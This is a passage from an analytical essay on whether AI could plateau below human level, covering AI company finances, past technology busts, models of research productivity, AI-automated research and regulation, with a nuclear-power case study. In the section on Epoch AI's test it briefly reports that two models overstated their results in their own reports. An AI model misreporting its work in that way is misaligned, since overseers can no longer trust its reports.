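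Better algorithms would do the most to shorten the wait. If they kept cutting the required compute tenfold every two years, a need for a million times more compute would shrink to 2,200 times more in a little over five years. A shortage of chips or electricity could therefore keep AI below human level for decades only if algorithms also nearly stopped improving.

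## Investment that stops paying for itself

Developers can get more chips and electricity only if someone pays for them. So far the money has come from customers, and from investors who expect many more customers. If each new generation of models cost far more than the last and earned only a little more, investors would eventually stop funding them. AI capabilities might then level off even though factories and power stations could support larger models.

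### How revenue pays for the next model

A developer trains a model, sells access to it, and spends part of the revenue on training a larger one. If the larger model does more useful work, it earns more, and the cycle repeats. Investors speed this up by paying now for models that will earn money later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a loop like this in its economic model of AI progress, where higher output finances more computing power and data.

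The developer can train the next model as long as

cost of the next model ≤ share of revenue left for training + money from investors.

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and earns $60 billion before the next one is ready, and half of the revenue is left for training. Each new model costs three times as much as the last but earns only twice as much. In billions of dollars:

| Model | Training cost | Revenue | Half of revenue | Cost of next model | Needed from investors |
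|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 120 | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| 3 | 90 | 240 | 120 | 270 | 150 |
| 4 | 270 | 480 | 240 | 810 | 570 |

The company looks healthy at the start, and its revenue keeps doubling. But the amount it needs from investors grows even faster than its costs, so at some point investors will refuse to provide it.

Without investors, the developer could still spend half of its revenue on training. Its successive training runs would cost $10 billion, $30 billion, $60 billion and $93 billion, eventually levelling off at about $196 billion. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a loop by multiplying the responses at each step. Here, 1 per cent more spending on training brings in about 0.63 per cent more revenue, and 1 per cent more revenue adds 1 per cent to the next training budget, so the strength is about 0.63. Spending could keep growing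 at a steady rate without investors if the strength were 1, but below 1 it levels off rather than collapsing.

### The accounts in late 2026

Companies are spending heavily on AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in November that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. About 93 per cent of that came from data centres. This is four times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earned in their latest quarter. The comparison exaggerates the gap between AI spending and earnings, because companies such as Google and Meta buy many of the chips for their own products, and a chip can earn money for several years.

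Revenue is also growing very fast. 80,000 Hours estimates that frontier AI (the most advanced models) brings in around $100 billion a year. Revenue tripled in 2024, grew 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 5.5-fold a year in the first nine months of 2026. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that spending on training was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace still roughly holds, revenue has been growing faster than the cost of training, the opposite of the example above.

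The financial figures for the two leading companies come from different kinds of sources. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the figures that Anthropic filed before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks. The Chinese news report *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026) gives OpenAI's adjusted loss, which excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based pay.

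| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Operating result including pay in shares | Loss of about $13.5 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |

The revenue figures aren't quite comparable because the companies treat sales through cloud providers differently (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Anthropic's AI, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If the provider kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI $80, although both would have $80 left. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion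 by its own method and $70 billion by a method meant to match Anthropic's.

Annualised revenue is also a projection. A company scales up its revenue for a quarter, a month or even a day to a full year. OpenAI's $10 billion quarter would give only $40 billion, so its $50 billion figure must reflect later or faster sales.

That figure has stopped rising. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that it was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below the company's target. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has about $130 billion on its balance sheet. If it could spend all of that, the money would last just under three years at the present rate. It is also struggling to raise another $20 billion.

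Two flat months at one company are weak evidence of a general stall. Customers disliked GPT-6.2, and some may have moved to a competitor. OpenAI replied that it was growing rapidly and that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

Anthropic's costs may be a better warning. Over the past year its revenue grew about twelvefold and its spending on computing nearly fivefold, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). But Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, calculates that the ratio of revenue to computing costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72 in the latest quarter, as computing costs rose by about 77 per cent and revenue by 47 per cent. If both rates continued, Anthropic would be spending more on computing than it earned within three quarters. They may not continue, since $5 billion of the cost came from short-term contracts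 that the company plans to replace with cheaper long-term ones.

Long-term contracts are cheaper but harder to escape. Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing, and must pay $447.5 billion of that before the end of 2030. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, it would take in about $290 billion in that time. Its managers have therefore bet that revenue will keep growing, although they warn in the prospectus that they "cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

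Investors have made the same bet. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic then went public in November at $1.5 trillion. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the valuation, Anthropic now needs about $540 billion to $700 billion, or growth of roughly 70 to 80 per cent a year. Even after the slowdown, it is growing much faster than that, at 47 per cent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Growth could slow a lot before it disappointed these investors, but it would have to continue.

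### How AI could run out of customers

80,000 Hours describes how the loop might break. If AI masters verifiable work but not messy work, developers' revenue stops growing once they have sold AI to everyone who needs verifiable work done. Meanwhile, free downloadable models catch up with the best commercial ones and force prices down. As profits shrink, investors fund fewer large training runs, and progress slows before AI reaches human level.

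Prices already show signs of pressure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes part of OpenAI's recovery to aggressive price cuts. Anthropic told investors that price reductions and discounts had cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them its revenue would have grown by about $6 billion instead of $5.4 billion, so the effect is still small. It could become much larger if competition forces developers to pass on the whole tenfold saving in compute that they make every two years. Customers would then have to buy ten times as much of the same service after two years to keep revenue level.

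Investors are also sensitive to margins. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic kept about 44 per cent of its revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. If that share fell below 35 per cent, the company's fair value would drop by 70 to 81 per cent. A modest price war could therefore cut off most of the money for the next model while the current one was still selling well.

But verifiable work is a large market. 80,000 Hours puts white-collar wages at about a quarter of world output, or $25 trillion a year. If AI did a tenth of that work and developers collected a fifth of the wages for it, they would earn $500 billion, five times what they earn now. That would pay for many training runs of the size planned for the next few years. At the growth rate of 2026, however, revenue would reach that level in less than a year, so this kind of stall could also come soon.

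The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that AI stays poor at messy work while all this money is going into improving it. AI has been getting better at freelance projects and at running simulated businesses, and each improvement opens a new market. The stall happens only if those improvements become too small or too expensive to attract new customers before developers have exhausted their existing markets.

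### What happened after earlier busts

Investors and governments have abandoned AI before, in periods that researchers call AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for Britain's Science Research Council that criticised AI for failing to deliver on its supporters' promises, and the government stopped supporting the research at most universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its AI funding at about the same time. Funding returned in the early 1980s, when Japan started a large national programme and the United States and Britain responded with their own.

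Another winter began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. Companies had also found that expert systems, programs built from thousands of hand-written rules, were expensive to maintain. Research continued on smaller budgets. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes, and in 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a network design that phones later used to recognise speech. But companies invested heavily in neural networks only after one won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

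British railway companies kept building after the boom of the 1840s collapsed. Share prices peaked in 1845 and had fallen by more than half by 1850. Companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had approved, but they finished lines they had already started, so the network grew from about 2,400 miles in 1845 to 6,000 in 1850. Construction then slowed until another boom in the 1860s.

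Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than anyone needed at the time. After share prices crashed in 2000, their investment fell by about half in three years. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network and reported assets of over $22 billion, went bankrupt in 2002. A Singaporean company later bought a controlling stake for $250 million. Internet traffic grew throughout the crash, and the cheap cable helped to make online video affordable.

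| Bust | What happened to the technology | Time until heavy investment returned |
|---|---|---|
| AI winter from about 1974 | Research continued with less money | 7–9 years |
| AI winter from 1987 | Neural networks improved slowly | About 25 years for large commercial investment |
| British railways from 1845 | The network more than doubled in five years | 10–15 years |
| Telecoms from 2000 | Traffic kept growing | About 5 years |

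In every case the funding shrank, but the technology kept improving or spreading. The winter that began in 1987 comes closest to a plateau. It lasted so long partly for lack of money, but also because neural networks needed more data and computing power than researchers had. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 ran on two graphics cards designed for video games, so the money behind the chips that ended the winter came from gaming rather than from AI investment.

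Chips might improve more slowly after an AI bust today than they did in the 1990s. AI is now the main business of the leading chip designer, so a crash in AI would reduce the money for better chips as well as better models. Sales of chips for phones and games would still pay for some of the research.

### How long a crash would hold AI back

Data centres and trained models remain usable after their owner goes bankrupt. If a data centre cost $50 billion and a new owner buys it for $10 billion, the new owner can earn the same rate of return with a fifth of the profit. AI services that were losing money could become profitable at once. Such sales help less with AI than they did with railways and cables, which last for decades, because AI chips may be obsolete in about five years. They would allow several years of cheap training before someone had to buy new chips.

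Some companies could also keep developing AI without investors. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta each made profits of $62 billion to $100 billion in 2024, mostly from businesses other than AI. 80,000 Hours says the industry has almost finished building computing clusters large enough for a $10 billion training run. Even if revenue stopped growing now, at least one of these companies would probably still attempt a run of that size. 80,000 Hours expects that an economic crisis would delay larger runs by several years.

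Governments might pay too, since advanced AI has obvious military uses. The Apollo programme cost roughly $300 billion in today's money, so a rich state could afford a few training runs at $10 billion or even $100 billion. Runs costing trillions would be much harder to fund. Governments might also withdraw their support, as they did in the AI winters, when they were the main funders of AI. Fear of a rival's AI would probably make a government more patient, but perhaps not if it had just watched the industry fail.

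The falling cost of a given level of performance is a stronger reason to expect only a delay. Suppose that after a crash nobody will spend more than $50 billion on a training run, and that human-level AI would take a run costing $5 trillion at that time. If the cost keeps falling tenfold every two years, it will reach $50 billion in four years. A crash would slow the decline, because developers would lay off researchers and run fewer experiments. If the cost fell only tenfold per decade, the wait would be 20 years, or 30 years if human-level AI needed a $50 trillion run, about half the world's annual output.

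A financial crash on its own would therefore probably delay human-level AI by between a few years and two decades. It is very unlikely to cause a permanent plateau, because investors can change their minds at any time, and better methods make it cheaper each year to try again. A crash would lead to a plateau only if human-level AI were extremely expensive with today's methods and researchers became very slow at finding better ones.

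## Research that gets harder, and AI that does research

A shortage of data, chips or money would end sooner if researchers kept finding better algorithms. But in many fields, each improvement has taken more work than the last. If AI research follows the same pattern, progress on algorithms could slow while AI is still below human level.

### More researchers for the same progress

Economists measure the problem by research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of people working to improve it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that it was falling sharply everywhere they looked, from whole industries to single firms. Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Warsh quotes the team's estimate in *The great productivity stagnation* that research productivity in the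 United States halves every 13 years. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same pace.

Thorstad uses this finding against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. He argues that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because this fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents".

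Thorstad is probably right about that, but he is disputing claims that AI will go far beyond human level. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he accepts that falling productivity may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His objection supports a plateau below human level only if human level is still very far away. Chips also kept improving while the research got harder. By his figures, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Chipmakers managed this by hiring more researchers, so progress in AI depends a lot on whether AI research can keep expanding too.

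### What happens when research effort stops growing

A standard equation for technological progress is

d*A*/d*t* = *cL*<sup>*k*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*b*</sup>.

*A* is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms, *L* is research effort, and the constant *c* sets the overall speed. The exponent *k* allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as many discoveries. The exponent *b*, which is above zero, measures how quickly research gets harder. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *cL*<sup>*k*</sup>/*A*<sup>*b*</sup>. If *b* is 1, doubling *A* halves the growth rate from the same research effort.

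Multiplying both sides by *bA*<sup>*b*−1</sup> instead gives

d(*A*<sup>*b*</sup>)/d*t* = *bcL*<sup>*k*</sup>,

so *A*<sup>*b*</sup> rises each year by an amount that depends only on that year's research effort. If *A*<sub>0</sub> is today's technology and *g* is its growth rate today, there are three cases:

1. Research effort grows at a steady rate *n*. Technology then grows exponentially. Its growth rate can hold steady only if *L*<sup>*k*</sup> and *A*<sup>*b*</sup> grow equally fast, so it settles at *kn*/*b*.
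2. Research effort stays constant. Then *A* = *A*<sub>0</sub>(1 + *bgt*)<sup>1/*b*</sup>. Growth keeps slowing, but technology eventually passes any level you care to name.
3. Research effort shrinks at a steady rate *η*. The yearly additions to *A*<sup>*b*</sup> then shrink exponentially and have a finite sum, so technology never passes *A*<sub>0</sub>(1 + *bg*/(*kη*))<sup>1/*b*</sup>.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on improving them, including computing power for experiments, have both tripled each year. That makes *k*/*b* equal to 1, compared with about one third in estimates for other technologies. AI research has therefore been unusually rewarding, but it has also needed a huge increase in effort. With *k* and *b* both equal to 1, the equation gives these efficiencies, as multiples of today's:

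| Years from now | Effort triples every year | Effort stays constant | Effort shrinks 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 243 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 12 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 56 | 21 |
| Limit | None | None | 22 |

Suppose human-level AI needs algorithms 100 times as efficient as today's. Developers would have them in about four years if effort kept tripling, in 90 years if it stayed constant, and never if it shrank by 5 per cent a year.

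Research effort can't keep tripling every year for long if people do all the work. If AI companies employed 10,000 researchers and tripled the number every year, they would need everyone alive in a little over 12 years. Computing power for experiments will also grow more slowly if chip production does.

### A shrinking population

The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, applied the shrinking case to the whole economy in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). Women need to have slightly more than two children each, on average, to keep a population constant. Jones cites figures of 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. If the world followed, there would be fewer and fewer people to have ideas. He calls the result the "Empty Planet", in which knowledge and living standards level off while the population gradually vanishes.

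With productivity growing by 1 per cent a year at the start and the population shrinking by 1 per cent a year, Jones finds that income per person would level off 60 to 90 per cent above today's. By his formula, half of that rise would take 49 to 73 years. (He gives 85 to 133 years, but those figures fit a population shrinking by half a per cent a year.)

This is the clearest model of a permanent plateau without a catastrophe, since no war or plague occurs and people never become poorer. If the efficiency of AI algorithms levelled off in the same way, below what human-level AI needs, AI would stay below human level permanently.

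However, the ceiling is permanent only if research effort keeps shrinking towards zero. A population shrinking by 1 per cent a year would fall from 8 billion to 8 million in about 690 years, and eventually nobody would be left. Harris could fairly call that a slow version of his first door. If the population stabilises at any level and some people still do research, the ceiling disappears. Even then, if effort in the earlier example shrank by 5 per cent a year for 50 years and then stayed constant, algorithms would still take another 940 years or so to become 100 times as efficient as today's.

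Jones describes a trap that might keep the population falling. As the population shrinks, the stock of knowledge per person rises and a new person's ideas add proportionately less to it. If a society waits too long to encourage larger families, even the policy that is best by its own values can lead to the Empty Planet. In his calibration, this happens once productivity growth falls below about 0.1 per cent a year. He adds that the decline might end if groups that have many children became a larger part of the population, medicine greatly reduced deaths, or AI produced the ideas instead.

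The economist Robin Hanson expects innovation to come almost to a halt as the world's population and economy shrink, and he has argued that human-level AI may not arrive before then. If it doesn't, it may have to wait until the population grows again, perhaps generations later.

Hanson's argument matters only if AI is still well short of human level late this century. In 2024, the United Nations projected that the world's population would keep growing until the 2080s. Even after that, 50 years of decline at 1 per cent a year would leave 61 per cent of the peak population, and doubling the share who do research would still produce more researchers than there were at the peak. AI companies employ such a small share of the world's people that money limits their hiring far more than population does.

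### When AI supplies the research effort

AI can't stop research from getting harder, but it can add to the research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the total amount of thinking AI does is growing more than 500 times faster than the amount people do. An input growing that fast goes from negligible to dominant suddenly. If AI did a thousandth as much research as people and its contribution grew twentyfold a year, it would do 40 per cent as much after two years and eight times as much after three. It is still unclear whether AI's thinking can replace the work of human researchers.

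If AI could do all the research itself, the ceiling would disappear. Suppose the research effort from a fixed stock of chips is proportional to *A*<sup>*m*</sup>, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers or more capable ones. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to *A*<sup>*mk*−*b*</sup>. If *mk* is greater than *b*, every advance speeds up the next one, and the equation gives infinite technology in finite time. If *mk* is smaller than *b*, growth slows down, but technology never reaches a limit. Even if *m* is zero, so that the AI researchers never improve, they would supply a constant effort for as long as someone replaced their chips. Escaping a permanent plateau therefore takes much less research feedback, the loop in which AI speeds up research into better AI, than an intelligence explosion does.

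The ceiling remains if people still have to do part of the work. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. In the example where effort shrinks by 5 per cent a year, a tenfold speed-up would raise the ceiling from 22 times today's efficiency to 215. Developers who needed a hundredfold improvement would then get it in about 12 years instead of never. Partial automation can therefore prevent a plateau below human level, even if it leaves a ceiling above that level.

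No real quantity can grow to infinity. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to past population figures, and it implied an infinite population by 2026. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect obstacles to bend any accelerating curve into an S shape, but they say nobody knows when this will begin in automated AI research. AI will plateau below human level only if the curve flattens early.

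### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration with no growth in human staff or computing power. They multiply three numbers:

1. The return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take this to be 1.
2. The proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
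3. The number of index points that developers gain when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. They take this to be 6.5.

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so each index point has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive, after models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 per cent a point, which makes the product 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, but they also think the benefit of each point is rising.

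The estimate is very sensitive to the return to research. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort triples, the return is about 2.1 instead of 1. The loop would then need less than 8 per cent a point and would already be strong enough. We can't rule out either result with the public data.

### How well AI does research

AI agents now do a lot of work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by the company's human researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. OpenAI's researchers are also writing more code and running more experiments, but neither is the same as finding better algorithms, and the company's computing power has grown too.

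Success rates are more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is rapid improvement in seven months. The October average combines rates ranging from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. For its earlier estimates, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge the sessions and left out those with an uncertain outcome. If it still does this, the figures may over-represent work that is easy to check.

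People still make most of the important decisions. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

Epoch AI tested whether AI can invent a new training method by itself. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), models tried to match a method that human researchers had recently devised, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the method, and they could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of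 the method.

This is a demanding comparison, because the human method was a success that its inventors chose to publish. Most human research projects would probably fall short of it too. A test built around one method also can't measure how often AI would make a useful discovery in a year of trying. But a model that exaggerates its own results makes more work for the people who check them.

AI's judgement about research may be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared AI's research decisions with human researchers'. Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. METR also finds rapid progress in the skills that AI research needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these skills are becoming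 harder to measure.

### Where the feedback could stall

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and final training runs used only 10 per cent. If a project takes a week of thinking and a week of computer time, an AI that thinks instantly will only halve the total. Better thinking might reduce the number of experiments needed, but Cunningham and colleagues discuss only one attempt to measure this, and it was inconclusive.

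Some algorithms may also be useful only with more compute than developers have. In an extreme model that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the level of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help until *A* equals *T*. After that, capability stays at *T*<sup>2</sup> until developers get more compute. But researchers may have found algorithms that need a lot of compute because they expected to have a lot. If the supply stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well without more compute.

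AI might also speed up only the easiest part of the search. If two procedures each use half of the compute in a training run and AI reduces one procedure's share to zero, the run still needs half as much compute as before. Progress then speeds up briefly, but slows again unless AI learns to improve the other procedure too.

The missing skill might be one that AI research doesn't need. The feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI can continue as long as AI gets better at improving algorithms, even if it gets no better at running a shop. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could leave AI superhuman at verifiable tasks and worse than people at messy work, although a narrow system might discover a learning method that closes the gap.

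### How feedback changes the other shortages

Shortages of chips, electricity or money could last much longer than they first appear to, because the fall in the cost of AI depends on growing research effort. In the earlier example, in which human-level AI needed a million times the compute of 2025, algorithms had to become about 455 times as efficient to make up for what chips and electricity couldn't supply. That would take a little over five years at the present pace. If the number of researchers and chips stopped growing, it could take centuries, unless AI supplied some of the missing effort:

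| How much AI adds to research | Strength of the loop | Years to a 455-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | About 410 |
| Productivity doubles with every 16 index points | 0.28 | About 100 |
| Productivity quadruples with every 16 index points | 0.56 | 28 |
| Productivity rises 15% with every index point | 1 | 5.6 |

These figures use Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, with algorithmic efficiency initially tripling each year. They show that research feedback can matter even if it is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion. At the strength implied by the Anthropic engineers' reports, it would cut a wait of four centuries to less than three decades. But the feedback would have to stay that strong for the whole period, and a shortage of chips for experiments would tend to weaken it.

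In a financial crash, companies would lay off human researchers, but they would also have idle chips, which could run AI researchers for little more than the price of electricity. A small team with good agents could then continue work that had needed a large laboratory. This is a reason to expect a shorter pause than the AI winters, when research depended almost entirely on people.

Using AI to do AI research is least certain to help with a shortage of data on messy work. Finding a method that learns as efficiently as people do is an open-ended problem, and AI is much better at improving a score that a computer can measure. If that remains true, AI could make its own training thousands of times cheaper and still fail at much of the work that people do.

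## Regulation and public opposition

Developers with plenty of data, chips and money still need permission to use them. A town might refuse a data centre because of the noise, a state might make AI companies pay for the harm their models cause, and a federal agency might restrict chip exports to weaken a rival. Together, these decisions could make it too slow or expensive to train better models. Unlike an agreement to stop, they could keep AI below human level without anyone intending it.

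### What each kind of rule limits

| Instrument | What it limits | How a developer or rival country could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for large models | Training runs, or revenue from finished models | Stay below the threshold, or train in another country |
| Liability for harm | Money | Buy insurance, lobby for a cap, or put risky work in a company with few assets |
| Siting and power permits | Data centres and electricity | Build in another town, or generate power on site |
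| Chip export rules | Chips, in the countries they target | Smuggle chips, rent them in a third country, or make them at home |
| Court orders | Whatever the judge names | Appeal, get the law changed, or leave the work to a company the order doesn't cover |

A licensing law needs a threshold, and training compute is the easiest quantity to measure. But as algorithms improve, developers will be able to train increasingly capable models without reaching the threshold. The regulator can lower it, but must then monitor many more developers.

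Liability discourages moderate harm better than extreme harm. If a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, the company that owns it would pay $1 billion a year on average. Anthropic, which earns $17 billion a quarter, could afford that. If the damage were $10 trillion, the average would be $100 billion a year. But no AI company could pay $10 trillion, so bankruptcy would limit what its shareholders lost. Governments can also cap liability, as the US Congress did for nuclear power in 1957.

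Local permit requirements can easily block one data centre without blocking the industry. Suppose a data centre needs ten approvals, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of success. It will get all ten only 35 per cent of the time. But a developer that applies in ten places has a nearly 99 per cent chance of getting full approval in at least one. A national licensing requirement is harder to avoid, because applying in more towns doesn't help.

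Delay is expensive even when the developer eventually wins. If a lawsuit keeps chips idle for one of their five useful years, the owner loses at least a fifth of the chips' value.

### How American utilities stopped ordering reactors

Nuclear power in the United States shows how much a mixture of rules, opposition and rising costs can slow a technology. Electricity companies, or utilities, took it up very quickly. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), they had ordered 70 gigawatts of reactors before the first full-scale plants came into service. Within a few years the orders stopped, as figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) show:

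| Year | Reactors that utilities ordered | Orders that they cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | 131 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |
| Total | 251 | 100 |

Safety rules multiplied during the same years. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), a think tank article, reports that the number of official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Some of the new rules dealt with real dangers, such as earthquakes, which regulators hadn't considered until a utility proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault.

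The changes were especially expensive because many applied to plants already under construction. Builders had to tear out finished work, which often meant altering the systems around it. A 1980 study found that workers lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and almost 6 hours redoing work.

Nuclear plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost about nine times as much. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports that plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200.

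These are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the builders had finished the plant in one night. Long delays make the full cost much higher. If a utility borrows at 8 per cent and spends the money evenly, interest adds about 22 per cent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and 64 per cent to one that takes twelve.

### How far regulation was to blame

Reactor orders had collapsed four years before the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which many people blame for the decline. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, part of a history from the American Nuclear Society, notes that utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine by the end of September 1974.

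The main reason for the cancellations was that utilities no longer expected to need so much electricity. Until 1972 they forecast that peak demand would grow by about 7 per cent a year, enough to double it in ten years. The 1973 oil embargo raised prices and slowed the economy. By the early 1980s the forecasts were between 1.8 and 4.2 per cent a year, at which demand would take 17 to 39 years to double. The Energy Information Administration found that lower forecasts played a part in about half of the 100 cancellations, and a shortage of capital in 44. Utilities said that regulation had contributed to 37, but never that it was the only cause.

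Those counts probably understate the effect of regulation, because stricter rules made plants slower and more expensive to build, and so harder to finance. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers the costs of 349 reactors in several countries. Pielke reports its finding that American reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. He concludes that the rise in costs was a policy choice.

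Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, agree that the accident raised costs, but argue that the industry was already in trouble, since 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations came before it. They also object that overnight costs leave out the interest that built up during long delays, and that in the modern era costs fell only in South Korea, where the figures come from the national utility without an independent audit.

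Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the causes in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. Indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, made up 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. New safety rules were one reason, but so were poor management and low morale. For the containment building around the reactor, the team attributed about 30 per cent of the cost increase from 1976 to 2017 directly to safety oversight on site. That figure excludes indirect costs and covers only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost, so it doesn't show how much regulation added to the total.

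Lower demand forecasts best explain why orders collapsed in 1975, while high costs and unstable rules help explain why they took so long to recover. Demand for AI is still growing fast, so stopping AI would depend much more on regulation than the collapse in orders did.

### Countries that kept building

Other countries also had strict safety standards, but many of them built reactors faster and more cheaply. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, compared costs in the United States, France and China. With figures from Pielke for Japan, South Korea and most of the construction times, the contrast is large:

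| Country | Change in construction cost | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rose about tenfold from the 1960s to the 2000s | Rose from 3–5 years to 12–17 years by the late 1970s |
| France | At least doubled over the same period | 5–8 years for its main early series |
| Japan | Fell until the late 1970s, then rose | About 4 years on average |
| South Korea | Fell by about 40% from the first reactor to the latest | 4–7 years for recent reactors |
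| China | Halved by the early 2000s, then stayed fairly stable | 5–6 years |

France and South Korea built the same reactor design many times and avoided changing it during construction. China also had stable rules, cheap state finance and a growing domestic supply of parts. But in the Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*, one of the researchers behind the Chinese figures warns against drawing broad conclusions from them.

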